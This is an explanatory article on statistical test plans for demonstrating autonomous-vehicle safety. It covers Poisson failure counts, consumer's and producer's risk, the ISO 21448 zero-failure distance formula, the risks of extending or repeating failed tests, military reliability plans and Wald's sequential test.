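# Statistical test plans for autonomous vehicle safety, the miles they need and the risks they carry

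## Counting failures over miles and the two ways a test can err

Developers who want to put autonomous vehicles on public roads, and regulators who decide whether to let them, need to know how often the vehicles will crash. The most direct way to find out is to drive the vehicles and count the crashes. A statistical test plan sets in advance how far the vehicles will drive and the most failures they can have and still pass. Engineers in manufacturing, electrical engineering and health care already used such plans when Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2023) worked out a version for self-driving cars in *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles*.

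The number of crashes in a test depends partly on luck. A vehicle that crashes too often may have few crashes during the test, while one that is safe enough may have many. Testers can't rule out either error, but they can calculate the probability of each, and these probabilities determine how many miles a test needs. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, estimates that a test based on deaths needs hundreds of millions of miles or more.

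"Failure" here means whatever event the test counts, such as a death, an injury crash, a crash in which an airbag deploys, or a disengagement. A disengagement occurs when the automated system hands over control or the test driver takes it.

### The Poisson model

Suppose a vehicle has a true failure rate m, the number of failures to expect per million miles, and drives τ million miles. The distance τ is the exposure, which some plans measure in hours or vehicle-days instead. On average the vehicle will have mτ failures. The actual number will differ from one test to the next, and the Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible count y:

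P(y failures) = (mτ)^y · e^(−mτ) / y!

In this formula e is about 2.718, and y! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to y, with 0! equal to 1.

Suppose the failure is an airbag crash, the true rate is 2 per million miles, and the test covers 1 million miles. The expected number of failures, mτ, is then 2, and the probability of seeing none is e^(−2) = 0.135, or about one in seven. The probability of one failure is 2 × 0.135 = 0.271, of two is (4/2) × 0.135 = 0.271 again, and of three is (8/6) × 0.135 = 0.180. A vehicle with half the crash rate would have no failures 37% of the time, so a crash-free million miles is only weak evidence of which of the two vehicles was tested. These rates are round numbers but realistic in size. Waymo, the robotaxi company, reports on its safety data hub that human drivers in its cities have 1.61 such crashes per million miles.

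The formula assumes that two failures practically never happen at the same moment, that the expected number of failures grows in proportion to the distance, and that one failure does not change the likelihood of another (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*).

The last of these may not hold for a self-driving fleet, because every vehicle runs the same software. If a flaw makes the cars misread one kind of roadwork, several may fail on the same morning when that roadwork appears on a busy street. Failure counts then vary more than the Poisson formula predicts, and the real chance of a wrong verdict is usually higher than the calculated one.

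If the failure rate is constant, only the total exposure matters, so ten vehicles driving 100,000 miles each provide the same evidence as one vehicle driving a million. But developers update their software, which can change the rate. Zheng and colleagues therefore use a constant-rate model for a system that has stopped improving and a changing-rate model for one that is still improving. In the changing-rate model, the failure count still follows a Poisson distribution, with the average rate over the test in place of m. The result is less meaningful, however, because the average includes software versions that will no longer be used.

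These test plans also assume that the test driving resembles the later use, which no formula can check. Betschinske and colleagues make their whole argument conditional on this and ask developers to justify their choice of routes. On Waymo's hub, the human benchmark for crashes with any reported injury is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Passing a test in Phoenix would therefore be little evidence of safety in San Francisco, however many miles the vehicle had driven.

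### Test plans and their two risks

A test plan is a pair of numbers (τ, c), where τ is the exposure and c is the number of failures allowed. If the vehicle has c or fewer failures, it passes, and the tester accepts the claim that its failure rate is low enough. More than c failures means that the count does not support the claim, but it does not prove that the vehicle is dangerous.

Judging a plan requires two rates to define "low enough". The requirement rate m1 is the rate at or above which a vehicle should not pass. The design rate m0 is lower, and a vehicle at or below it should pass. Zheng and colleagues call the gap between them the indifference region, because it matters little whether a vehicle in that range passes or fails.

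Each rate comes with its own error. The consumer's risk is the probability that a vehicle at m1 passes, and the producer's risk is the probability that a vehicle at m0 fails. Both are sums of Poisson terms:

Consumer's risk = sum, for y from 0 to c, of (m1τ)^y · e^(−m1τ) / y!

Producer's risk = 1 − sum, for y from 0 to c, of (m0τ)^y · e^(−m0τ) / y!

When m1 is 2 airbag crashes per million miles and m0 is 1, a test that runs for 1 million miles and allows one crash has a consumer's risk of 0.135 + 0.271, or 41%. The producer's risk is 26%. With both risks this high, the test barely distinguishes the two crash rates.

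A test of five million miles does better. Over that distance, a vehicle at m1 is expected to have ten crashes and a vehicle at m0 five. If the plan allows five crashes, the consumer's risk is 6.7% and the producer's risk is 38.4%. Changing the number of allowed crashes, c, without adding miles lowers one risk but raises the other. A developer might reasonably object to failing more than a third of good vehicles and ask for seven allowed crashes, which would cut the producer's risk to 13.3% but raise the consumer's risk to 22.0%. A worried regulator might ask for four, which would cut the consumer's risk to 2.9% but fail 56% of good vehicles.

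More test miles can lower both the consumer's risk and the producer's risk. With 10 million miles and 13 allowed crashes, the consumer's risk is 6.6%, about as low as in the strict five-million-mile plan, and the producer's risk is 13.6%, about as low as in the lenient one.

The risks describe a plan at only two failure rates. Its operating characteristic curve covers the others by plotting the probability of passing against the true failure rate. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, a page in the US standards institute's engineering statistics handbook, treats this curve as the main tool for studying a plan. The handbook is about sampling items from a factory lot, so its plans pair c with a number of items instead of a distance. Here are points on the curves of four plans for airbag crashes.

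| Plan (million miles, allowed crashes) | Passes at 0.5 per million | Passes at 1 (m0) | Passes at 1.5 | Passes at 2 (m1) | Passes at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 95.8% | 61.6% | 24.1% | 6.7% | 0.3% |
| (5, 7) | 99.6% | 86.7% | 52.5% | 22.0% | 1.8% |
| (10, 13) | 99.9% | 86.4% | 36.3% | 6.6% | under 0.1% |
| (20, 28) | over 99.9% | 96.6% | 40.3% | 2.9% | under 0.1% |

The consumer's risk is the value in the m1 column, and the producer's risk is 100% minus the value in the m0 column. Every curve falls from left to right, so a vehicle with a failure rate above m1 is less likely to pass than one exactly at m1. It is therefore enough to calculate the consumer's risk at m1.

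A perfect test would pass every safe vehicle and fail every unsafe one, so its curve would have a vertical drop. More exposure makes the drop steeper, but no finite exposure makes it vertical. SaRS's *Reliability Demonstration Plans*, a chapter of a British manual on reliability, states that bringing both risks to zero would take an infinitely long test.

The miles a plan needs depend heavily on the gap between the two rates. With m1 at 2 and m0 at 1, the shortest fixed plan that holds both risks at 5% takes about 15.7 million miles and allows 22 crashes. If m0 is 1.5, the rates differ by a quarter instead of a half, and the exposure rises to roughly 75 million miles. A developer whose vehicle is only slightly better than required therefore needs a far longer test than one whose vehicle is much better.

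All of these figures assume that the plan stays fixed once driving begins. If a developer reruns a failed (5, 5) test without changing anything, a vehicle at m1 has a 13% chance of passing at least once in two attempts, nearly double the stated consumer's risk. Betschinske and colleagues rule out extending a failed test for the same reason.

### One error under two names

Statisticians usually describe these errors in terms of hypothesis tests, which readers who move between road safety and reliability engineering can easily misread. A hypothesis test starts with a null hypothesis, a statement that stands unless the data give strong enough evidence against it. A type I error is rejecting a true null hypothesis, and a type II error is failing to reject a false one. Authors commonly write α and β for their respective probabilities.

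Kalra and Paddock's null hypothesis is that the autonomous vehicle's failure rate is at or above that of human drivers, so the burden of proof is on showing that the vehicle is safer. A type I error means concluding that the vehicle is safer than a human driver when it is not, and the probability of this error is the consumer's risk. Betschinske and colleagues set up their test the same way, with the null hypothesis that the system is worse than acceptable.

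NIST uses the opposite convention. In a factory, the natural starting assumption is that the lot is good, so a type I error means rejecting a good lot, and α is the producer's risk. SaRS uses the letters the same way.

| What goes wrong | Null hypothesis: "no safer than a human driver" | Null hypothesis: "the product is good" |
|---|---|---|
| A vehicle at m1 passes (consumer's risk) | Type I error, α | Type II error, β |
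| A vehicle at m0 fails (producer's risk) | Type II error, β | Type I error, α |

If a plan states only that α = 5% and β = 20%, it passes one in twenty vehicles at the requirement rate under Kalra and Paddock's convention, but one in five under NIST's. Betschinske and colleagues note that ISO 21448, an international safety standard for driving functions, uses α in one formula for the confidence level, so a value of 0.95 there corresponds to 0.05 in most other places. It is therefore safer to check which vehicle passes or fails by mistake than to rely on the letters.

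In the road-safety convention, "95% confidence" means a consumer's risk of 5%, so a vehicle exactly at m1 would pass such a test one time in twenty. The probability that a vehicle is unsafe given that it passed is a separate quantity, the posterior consumer's risk, which depends on what one believed about the vehicle before the test. If a hundred developers all submit vehicles at m1, about five will pass, and all five should have failed. A pass at 95% confidence therefore does not mean that the vehicle has a 95% probability of being safe.

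Power is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is false, calculated for a particular true rate. At the design rate, it equals one minus the producer's risk. A test with 80% power at m0 fails a fifth of the vehicles that are as good as m0.

NIST gives 1% to 20% as the typical range for both the producer's risk and the consumer's risk. Deciding which should be smaller requires a judgment about harm, and the names are slightly misleading for self-driving cars. A false pass endangers the public, but a false fail can harm the public as well as the producer. Kalra and Paddock point out that it can delay a technology that would have prevented crashes, leaving people exposed to human drivers for longer.

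### Which failure to count

Everything so far applies to any kind of failure, but the miles needed depend on how rare that kind is. The two risks depend on the failure rate and the miles driven only through their product, so if failures are a hundred times rarer, the same plan needs a hundred times the distance.

*Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, reports that Americans drove about 3.29 trillion miles in 2024. Police reported an estimated 6.18 million crashes, of which 1.68 million injured someone without killing anyone and 36,297 were fatal. Suppose m1 is the human rate for each of these three categories in turn (all police-reported crashes, injury crashes and fatal crashes), m0 is half of m1, and both risks are 5%. The plan then allows 22 failures in every case, but the miles required differ greatly.

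| Failure | US rate in 2024, per million miles | Exposure the plan needs |
|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crash | 1.88 | 17 million miles |
| Injury crash | 0.51 | 62 million miles |
| Fatal crash | 0.011 | 2.9 billion miles |

Testing the rate of injury crashes takes less than four times as many miles as testing the rate of all crashes, but testing the rate of fatal crashes takes 46 times as many miles as testing the rate of injury crashes. A developer can therefore hope to test for injuries long before it can test for deaths, even though people most want to know about deaths.

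Counting frequent failures makes a test shorter, but records of human driving are least complete for those failures. Waymo cites a regulator's estimate that 60% of crashes with only property damage are never reported to the police, compared with 32% of injury crashes. A developer that reports every minor crash would therefore look worse than human drivers, who report fewer than half of theirs.

The human death rate also changes. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) gives a provisional figure for 2025 of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, down from 1.19 the year before. That one-year improvement alone adds about 8% to the miles a test against that rate needs.

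### Crashes, crashed vehicles and injured people

The same kind of failure can be counted at different levels, and human and robotaxi statistics often use different ones. Waymo gives an example. Two human-driven cars each travel 100 miles and then collide with each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, a crash-level rate of 0.5 per 100 miles. It is also two crashed vehicles in 200 miles, a vehicle-level rate of 1 per 100 miles. If a single self-driving car then travels 100 miles and collides with a car from outside its fleet, the fleet's record has one crash in 100 miles. Compared with the human crash-level rate, the self-driving car looks twice as dangerous, although it, like each of the first two cars, traveled 100 miles and had one collision.

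The mistake is easy to make because official summaries usually list crashes rather than crashed vehicles. For 2022, Waymo gives 5.9 million police-reported crashes in the United States, involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo has an interest in using the second rate, which is about 78% higher and makes its own record look better. But the second rate is the right comparison, because a fleet's record counts each of its own vehicles' collisions against only that fleet's miles, so the human figure has to count every crashed vehicle too.

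The mismatch could cause a test plan to reject a car that is safer than human drivers. A self-driving car that crashes half as often as a human-driven one would have about 1.65 crashed vehicles per million miles. If a planner wrongly sets m1 at the crash-level rate and allows 22 failures over 17 million miles, the car will have about 28 failures on average and will fail the test about 85% of the time. With the right benchmark, a plan of the same design would need under 10 million miles, and the car would fail only 5% of the time.

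Rates can also count people, as do the 1.19 deaths and NHTSA's 74 injured people per 100 million miles. Such rates are useful for measuring the burden of crashes on a country, but they suit a test plan badly because the Poisson model assumes that failures do not arrive together. People in the same car are often hurt together, and in 2024 there were about 1.4 injured people for every non-fatal injury crash. If a plan counted injured people as failures, one collision with a full minibus could account for half the failures it allows.

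Waymo also objects that the person-level rate can fall as a fleet grows, even if driving does not improve. In a larger fleet, more crashes involve two of the fleet's own vehicles. The number of people hurt per crash stays the same, but the miles of both vehicles now count. The data for a person-level comparison are also missing, because the federal order that requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles collects the worst injury in each crash but not the number of people injured at each level of severity.

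## The zero-failure test in the ISO 21448 safety standard

The shortest test for any given consumer's risk is one that allows no failures. ISO 21448, a car-safety standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), contains a formula for such a test, with automatic emergency braking as its main example.

ISO 21448 covers harm that a car causes when nothing in it has broken. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in hardware and software. For example, a working camera can miss an obstacle against a low sun, and a planning algorithm can do exactly what its designers specified and still surprise the driver behind. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), the current edition of ISO 21448, uses the term "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF, for the absence of unreasonable risk from such shortcomings. Its forerunner, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2019), mainly concerned emergency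 braking and driver assistance, and the 2022 edition extended the scope to all levels of driving automation. A second edition of the standard reached the working-draft stage in July 2026.

The standard has some legal weight. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, 2023) point out that a UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires safety auditors to be competent in the standard. Germany's rules for autonomous vehicles accept compliance with it as a state-of-the-art safety assessment. But Putze and colleagues find that its clauses on risk evaluation and validation never require a developer to quantify risk. The zero-failure formula is in an annex that ISO labels "informative", which means it is guidance, not a requirement.

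### The braking example

An automatic emergency braking system brakes when it detects an imminent collision, but it sometimes brakes unnecessarily. ISO's 2019 text mentions manhole covers, tunnels and drink cans, whose radar echoes the system can mistake for an obstacle. The test therefore counts unintended braking as a failure, which the ISO text defines as braking for longer than 340 milliseconds when an attentive driver would see no need for it.

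Betschinske and colleagues work through the 2022 version of the example step by step. The developer first checks whether the hazard is harmless or generally controllable by the people involved, and can drop it if so. Unintended braking is neither, because the car behind may not stop in time.

Few hazards are exempt from this check. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, give the example of a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads but wrongly judges a road to be suitable. They rated this hazard below the lowest safety level under ISO 26262 because the driver remains responsible, but it still needs a criterion for acceptable risk under ISO 21448.

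Next comes the benchmark. In the braking example, unintended brakings must be no more frequent than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. If all vehicles in a country drive M miles a year and have A rear-end collisions, the average distance between collisions is

B = M / A

ISO suggests a high estimate of M and a low estimate of A, which makes B longer and the test stricter. For example, if M were 3 trillion miles and A were 1.5 million rear-end collisions (both made-up figures), B would be 2 million miles.

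The test counts unintended brakings and compares them with a benchmark for collisions. Treating each braking as a collision is strict, because many happen with nobody close behind. But Betschinske and colleagues note that emergency braking can't prevent every rear-end collision. A system that caused as many collisions as human drivers do now would therefore cause more than it could prevent.

The developer then adjusts the benchmark. Safety factors greater than 1, which ISO writes as κ1 and y, lower the accepted rate below the human one. Another factor, κ2, is less than 1 and corrects for collisions in the statistics that happened after a human driver braked for a good reason. With a single safety factor of 2 and no other correction, the accepted rate in the example, called the requirement rate m1, is one unintended braking per 4 million miles, or 0.25 per million.

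### Principles for an acceptable risk

ISO 21448 lists four principles from which a developer can derive a benchmark, and allows other principles. It does not prescribe any benchmark, including rear-end collisions by human drivers.

Under a positive risk balance, a system has to prevent more harm than it causes. Betschinske and colleagues interpret the braking example this way because emergency braking is meant to prevent the collisions that unintended braking can cause. GAMAB, a French abbreviation for "globally at least as good", compares the total risk of a new system with that of existing systems that do a similar job. ISO would therefore accept a higher risk from one hazard if lower risks from others made up for it.

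Under minimal endogenous mortality (MEM), a new technology may add only a small fraction to the death rate of the age group least likely to die. Under the fourth principle, "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), the developer weighs the remaining risk against the sacrifice needed to reduce it further. ALARP is the hardest of the four to turn into a test plan because the acceptable risk depends on what further safety measures would cost.

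Two problems remain whichever principle the developer picks. First, a low average can hide a situation in which the car always fails, such as a structure that makes it brake too hard every time it passes. Under ISO's 2019 text, such a car is unacceptable even if the fleet's overall rate is very low. Second, several kinds of behavior can lead to the same injury. In an example from Putze and colleagues, a truck sheds plates of ice, and the car behind might hit the ice because it followed too closely or because it swerved badly. If the developer tests each behavior separately against the full accepted rate, both can pass while together they cause injuries at up to twice that rate. Putze and colleagues criticize ISO's example for not adding the rates together.

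### Deriving the distance

For a vehicle at m1 that drives τ million miles, the Poisson formula gives the probability of zero failures as

P(0 failures) = (m1τ)^0 · e^(−m1τ) / 0! = e^(−m1τ)

In a zero-failure test this is also the probability of passing, and so it is the consumer's risk. Setting it equal to the risk α that the tester will tolerate, and taking logarithms, gives −m1τ = ln(α), or

τ = −ln(α) / m1

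With α at 5%, −ln(α) is 3.0, so the test must cover a distance in which a vehicle at m1 would have 3.0 failures on average, however rare the failure is. In the braking example, that distance is 3.0 / 0.25, or 12 million miles. The same formula applied to deaths gives Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles.

ISO writes the formula as τ = −ln(1 − α) / λ, where α is the confidence and λ is the accepted rate. The 2019 text mistakenly states that a failure-free test shows a rate "greater than or equal to" λ, when the formula supports a rate less than or equal to λ.

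More important, ISO sets no confidence level. According to a note in the 2019 text, the distance at 63% confidence is 1/λ. This is convenient, but the test is weak. In the braking example it would take only 4 million miles, and a vehicle at m1 would pass 37% of the time. Betschinske and colleagues put the confidence in the 2022 edition at 67%, but their calculation that 99% confidence would take 4.6 times the distance fits 63%. They warn that lowering the confidence without a good reason could look like negligence.

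### The producer's risk

The formula contains m1 but not m0, so a developer can apply it without ever asking how often a good vehicle would fail. The answer is easy to calculate. A vehicle at m0 passes with probability e^(−m0τ), which makes the producer's risk

1 − e^(−m0τ) = 1 − α^(m0/m1)

A system that brakes unintentionally at half the accepted rate will do so 1.5 times on average over 12 million miles. It has a 78% chance of doing so at least once and failing the test. Even at a tenth of the accepted rate, the chance of failing is 26%.

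| Consumer's risk | Average failures at m1 | Distance in the braking example (million miles) | Producer's risk if m0 is half of m1 | Producer's risk if m0 is a tenth of m1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 1.0 | 4.0 | 39% | 10% |
| 10% | 2.3 | 9.2 | 68% | 21% |
| 5% | 3.0 | 12.0 | 78% | 26% |
| 1% | 4.6 | 18.4 | 90% | 37% |

In a zero-failure test, unlike in a plan that allows failures, extra miles only lower the developer's chance of passing, because each one is another chance to fail. To have a 95% chance of passing at a consumer's risk of 5%, a vehicle would need a failure rate about 1/58 of the maximum allowed.

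In return, the developer gets a short test. With m1 at 2 airbag crashes per million miles and m0 at 1, a plan that holds both risks at 5% takes 15.7 million miles. The zero-failure test takes 1.5 million, but its producer's risk is 78% instead of 5%.

Failing a zero-failure test is also weak evidence that a vehicle is unsafe. Vehicles at m1 fail the test 95% of the time and vehicles twice as good fail it 78% of the time, so failing the test barely distinguishes the two. Passing is more informative because the better vehicle is about 4.5 times as likely to pass.

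### Extending or repeating a failed test

A developer whose car brakes once for no reason in 12 million miles might want to drive another 7 million and apply a plan that allows one failure in 19 million miles. This can seem reasonable because that plan also has a consumer's risk of 5%.

Extending the test after a failure gives the vehicle a second chance to pass. A vehicle at m1 has a 5% chance of completing the first 12 million miles without a failure, and a further 2.6% chance of failing once in those miles and then completing the extra 7 million without another. The real consumer's risk is therefore 7.6%. It rises to 9.4% if the developer is also ready to extend the test to 25 million miles after a second failure. Statisticians call extending a test in this way optional stopping. Betschinske and colleagues require a new test after a failure, rather than an extension.

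Some people would accept extending the test after a failure. ISO took its formula from *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997), which derives it differently. The paper first treats every failure rate as equally likely, then updates those probabilities with the test results and calculates the probability that the rate is below the limit. For a failure-free test, this method requires the same distance as before. After a failure, only the total distance and the total number of failures matter, and one failure in 19 million miles is acceptable.

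Both calculations are correct. Littlewood and Wright calculate what to believe about one system, given a particular starting belief. A regulator who judges many developers also has good reason to care about the consumer's risk, which, unlike Littlewood and Wright's result, depends on when developers may stop testing.

Starting again from zero avoids the extension, but each new attempt still gives the vehicle another chance to pass. A vehicle at m1 has a 95% chance of failing each attempt, so it has a 77% chance (0.95^5) of failing five in a row and a 23% chance of passing at least once. With 14 attempts, it is more likely than not to pass. The table gives the same calculation for other vehicles, each tested at a consumer's risk of 5% and never changed between attempts. The last column gives the average total distance a vehicle would drive if the developer restarted after every failure until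 it passed.

| True failure rate | Passes the first attempt | Passes at least once in five | Average distance until it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of m1 | 74% | 99.9% | 1.2 test lengths |
| A quarter of m1 | 47% | 96% | 1.5 test lengths |
| Half of m1 | 22% | 72% | 2.3 test lengths |
| m1 | 5% | 23% | 6.3 test lengths |
| Twice m1 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 67 test lengths |

Repeating the test gives good vehicles more chances to pass, which partly offsets the high producer's risk of a single test. But it also favors developers who are willing to keep testing, whether or not their vehicles are safe. In the braking example, a developer with a system at m1 could expect to pass after about 76 million miles without improving it. A regulator who sees only the successful run couldn't tell that earlier runs had failed, so developers need to report those too.

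### Changing the software after a failure

After a failure, a developer will usually look for the cause and fix it. The car then differs, at least in its software, from the one that failed, so a fresh test of the same length seems fair.

Littlewood and Wright met this question in the assessment of a nuclear reactor's software-based shutdown system. The system had to be shown, with 99% confidence, to have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each time the reactor needed it. They calculated that this would take 4,602 simulated emergencies without a failure. One proposal was to fix any fault that appeared and then repeat the whole test. This looks cautious because the system's earlier successes no longer count.

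However, restarting the test after a failure also ignores the evidence from that failure. By Littlewood and Wright's rule, a system that first fails on the 1,000th emergency needs to handle another 5,635 without a failure, about a thousand more than a fresh test would require. The fresh test is stricter only if the first failure comes after the 2,033rd emergency. For the 12-million-mile braking test, it is stricter only if the first failure comes after about 7 million miles. A car that brakes for no reason after 1 million miles should drive another 18 million without a failure, while a restarted test would require only 12 million. ISO's 2019 text cites this result and warns developers to take care when a problem appears early.

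The rule assumes that the repair achieved nothing. Littlewood and Wright defend this assumption by arguing that software faults differ enormously in how often they cause failures. Removing one may barely change the overall failure rate, and the tester can't tell whether it has.

A repair can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one. Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that their calculation does not cover this. This risk is a good reason to require at least a full new test, even when the failure came late and their calculation would allow a shorter one. They prefer a different rule, which requires a high probability of no failures over a stated period of future use. Under that rule, the next test is always longer than the last. In one version, even a failure on the last of the 4,602 emergencies leads to a new test of 4,627.

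In its 2019 text, ISO tells developers to decide before testing begins which changes will restart the distance count, but it leaves the criterion to them. If every software update restarts the count, a fleet of 100 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would have to keep the same software for 2.4 years to complete the 12-million-mile braking test, and for 55 years to complete Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. If some updates don't restart it, the total combines miles driven on different software versions. ISO accepts that driving the full distance can be impractical, and lets developers replace part of it with simulation and with knowledge of similar systems.

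## Military reliability test plans that allow failures or stop early

A military buyer of electronic equipment has to consider both risks, because accepting a radar that breaks down too often leaves crews without one when they need it, and rejecting a good radar wastes the test and makes the buyer wait for another. The US military's test plans therefore state the producer's risk, which the ISO 21448 formula leaves out, as well as the consumer's risk. Most of the plans let equipment fail a few times and still pass, and some let the tester stop as soon as the result is clear enough.

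### From factory lots to operating hours

The plans grew out of factory inspection. In the 1920s Harold Dodge and Harry Romig of Bell Telephone Laboratories worked out how many items an inspector should sample from a lot and how many of those could be defective before the lot was rejected. The terms "consumer's risk" and "producer's risk" come from their work. During the Second World War Abraham Wald, at Columbia University, developed a method in which the inspector decides after each item whether to accept the lot, reject it or inspect another item.

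A buyer of radios wants to know how long they run between failures, as well as what share is defective. In the 1950s Benjamin Epstein and Milton Sobel adapted the factory methods to operating time. They assumed that the times between failures follow an exponential distribution, which is equivalent to the constant-rate Poisson model. Epstein's *Truncated Life Tests in the Exponential Case* gave formulas for the average length of a test that stops at a preset time or number of failures, and for the probability of passing. Epstein and Sobel's *Sequential Life Tests in the Exponential Case* (1955) applied Wald's method to a test with two stated failure rates and two stated risks.

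The US military included both test plans that allow failures and plans that can stop early in a standard, MIL-STD-781. EverySpec's *MIL-STD-781D* (1986), an entry in an online archive, lists revisions from 1977 and 1986. According to Document Center's *MIL-STD-781* (1996), a bookseller's record, a notice in October 1996 cancelled the standard and referred users to MIL-HDBK-781A, a handbook that contains the test methods but has no contractual force.

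That handbook is the Department of Defense's *Reliability Test Methods, Plans, and Environments for Engineering, Development Qualification, and Production* (1996). The handbook states in its first pages that if anyone cites it as a requirement, contractors don't have to comply. GlobalSpec, a catalogue of standards, still lists it as active, so its test plans remain current, but only as advice.

### Solving for the miles and the allowed failures

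The discrimination ratio, d = m1/m0, is the requirement rate divided by the design rate. With a ratio of 2, a vehicle that should pass has half the failure rate of one that should not. The department uses the mean time between failures, which is the inverse of the failure rate, but the ratio is the same.

A planner chooses d and the two risks, then finds τ and c. The easiest way is to first find m1τ, the average number of failures for a vehicle at m1, and then convert it to miles.

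The search starts at c = 0. The planner finds the m1τ at which the consumer's risk equals its target, then calculates the producer's risk for that exposure. If the producer's risk is above its target, the planner allows one more failure and repeats both steps. Here is part of the search for a ratio of 2 and a target of 10% for each risk.

| Allowed failures (c) | m1τ for a consumer's risk of 10% | Producer's risk |
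|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | 68% |
| 1 | 3.9 | 58% |
| 5 | 9.3 | 32% |
| 9 | 14.2 | 18% |
| 13 | 19.0 | 10.1% |
| 14 | 20.1 | 8.7% |

A plan that allows 13 failures narrowly misses the target. The department accepts 13 and reduces m1τ to 18.8, which makes the consumer's risk 10.6% and the producer's risk 9.6%.

The handbook has twelve standard fixed-length plans of this kind, and the table below gives five. The last two columns show their lengths in miles, with m1 set to Kalra and Paddock's rates for US drivers, 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

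| Ratio (d) | m1τ | Allowed failures | Consumer's risk | Producer's risk | Miles, counting deaths | Miles, counting injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.3 | 5 | 9.9% | 9.4% | 850 million | 12 million |
| 2 | 18.8 | 13 | 10.6% | 9.6% | 1.7 billion | 24 million |
| 1.5 | 45.0 | 36 | 9.9% | 12.0% | 4.1 billion | 58 million |
| 2 | 7.8 | 5 | 21.0% | 19.9% | 720 million | 10 million |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0 | 33.3% | 30.7% | 100 million | 1.4 million |

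A fleet of 100 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would take about five years to drive the 24 million miles and about 345 years for the 1.7 billion. These distances are only a guide, because both rates are based on the number of people rather than the number of crashes.

The last row is the only one of the twelve plans that allows no failures, and the department lists it in a separate table of "high-risk" plans. Keeping the test that short while still passing most good equipment requires a consumer's risk of one in three, even when that equipment is three times better than the requirement.

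A rule of thumb shows why the ratio matters so much. The square root of a Poisson count varies by about the same amount, a standard deviation of one half, whatever the average. When the two risks are equal, this gives

m1τ ≈ (z / (1 − 1/√d))²

where z is 1.28 for risks of 10% and 1.645 for risks of 5%. For a ratio of 2 and risks of 10%, the rule gives 19.1, close to the handbook's 18.8. As d approaches 1, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and the exposure grows without limit. With a ratio of 1.1, m1τ is about 760, so a developer whose vehicle has 9% fewer deaths than human drivers would need about 70 billion miles to show it.

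Developers more often have a fixed number of miles and want to know what they can show with them. The handbook has tables for this too. Suppose the miles are enough for an m1τ of 9.3 and the buyer insists on a consumer's risk of 10%. The closest plan allows five failures. Under that plan, a maker who wants at most a 10% chance of failing the test needs equipment 2.94 times better than the requirement. If the maker accepts a 30% chance, the equipment needs to be only 2.05 times better.

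The Department of Defense advises choosing the ratio carefully because a high ratio shortens the test but sets a design rate that the maker may be unable to reach. For a self-driving car, a ratio of 3 makes the test practical only for a developer who has cut failures by two-thirds.

### Looking at the count too often

A fixed-length test can end early only if the vehicle has more than c failures, because it has then failed and further driving can't change that. Equipment can't pass early, even when stopping looks harmless. For example, one of the department's plans allows two failures over an m1τ of 4.3, and equipment that has reached 4.0 without a failure must still finish the test.

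Stopping there would be harmless, because reaching 4.0 without a failure is strong evidence by itself. Problems arise when the tester treats every moment as a possible end of the test, as in the extended braking test of the previous section. Suppose a developer wants a consumer's risk of 10% and tries the plans with that risk one after another. The vehicle passes if it has had no failures when m1τ reaches 2.3, no more than one at 3.9, no more than two at 5.3, and so on.

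Each of these plans has a consumer's risk of 10% when used alone. If the developer applies them one after another, a vehicle at m1 has a 14.7% chance of passing by the second look, 20.1% by the fourth and 25.7% by the eighth. With no limit on the number of looks, the vehicle is certain to pass eventually, because its failure count drifts above and below its average and the developer stops only when the count is low enough to pass.

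Running a new significance test on each of Waymo's periodic data releases would be the same error, which occurs wherever data arrive gradually. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026), a paper on evaluating machine-learning models, gives the usual remedy for cases where the data will be tested a limited number of times. The tester fixes that number in advance and applies a stricter threshold each time than a single test would need.

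The department has a version of this for its fixed-length plans, meant for managers under pressure to finish. In the ratio-2 plan with both risks near 10%, this version allows a pass at an m1τ of 5.6 with one failure, or at 7.2 with two. Both risks stay just above 10%. A very good product finishes much sooner, but a borderline one takes 38% longer because the longest possible test grows from 18.8 to 26.0. The number of allowed failures rises from 13 to 16.

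### Wald's sequential test

Wald's method does away with the fixed length altogether. After every mile, the tester compares how well the two rates explain what has happened so far. If the vehicle has had y failures over an exposure τ, the Poisson formula gives one probability of that result for a vehicle at m1 and another for a vehicle at m0. Dividing the first by the second cancels the y! and leaves the likelihood ratio

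L = (m1/m0)^y · e^(−(m1 − m0)τ)

Each failure multiplies L by the discrimination ratio, and each mile without a failure shrinks it a little. A large L favors m1, and a small one favors m0. The tester stops when L leaves a band between two limits:

Pass when L ≤ B, where B = consumer's risk / (1 − producer's risk)

Fail when L ≥ A, where A = (1 − consumer's risk) / producer's risk

Otherwise the test continues. The formulas for A and B follow from the definition of L. Any sequence of events that ends in a pass has L at most B, so it is at most B times as likely for a vehicle at m1 as for one at m0. Adding up all these sequences shows that the chance of passing at m1 is at most B times the chance at m0. The chance of passing is the consumer's risk at m1 and one minus the producer's risk at m0, which gives the formula for B. The same reasoning about failing gives A.

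Taking logarithms turns the limits into straight lines on a chart of failures against miles:

Pass when τ ≥ (−ln B + y · ln d) / (m1 − m0)

Fail when τ ≤ (y · ln d − ln A) / (m1 − m0)

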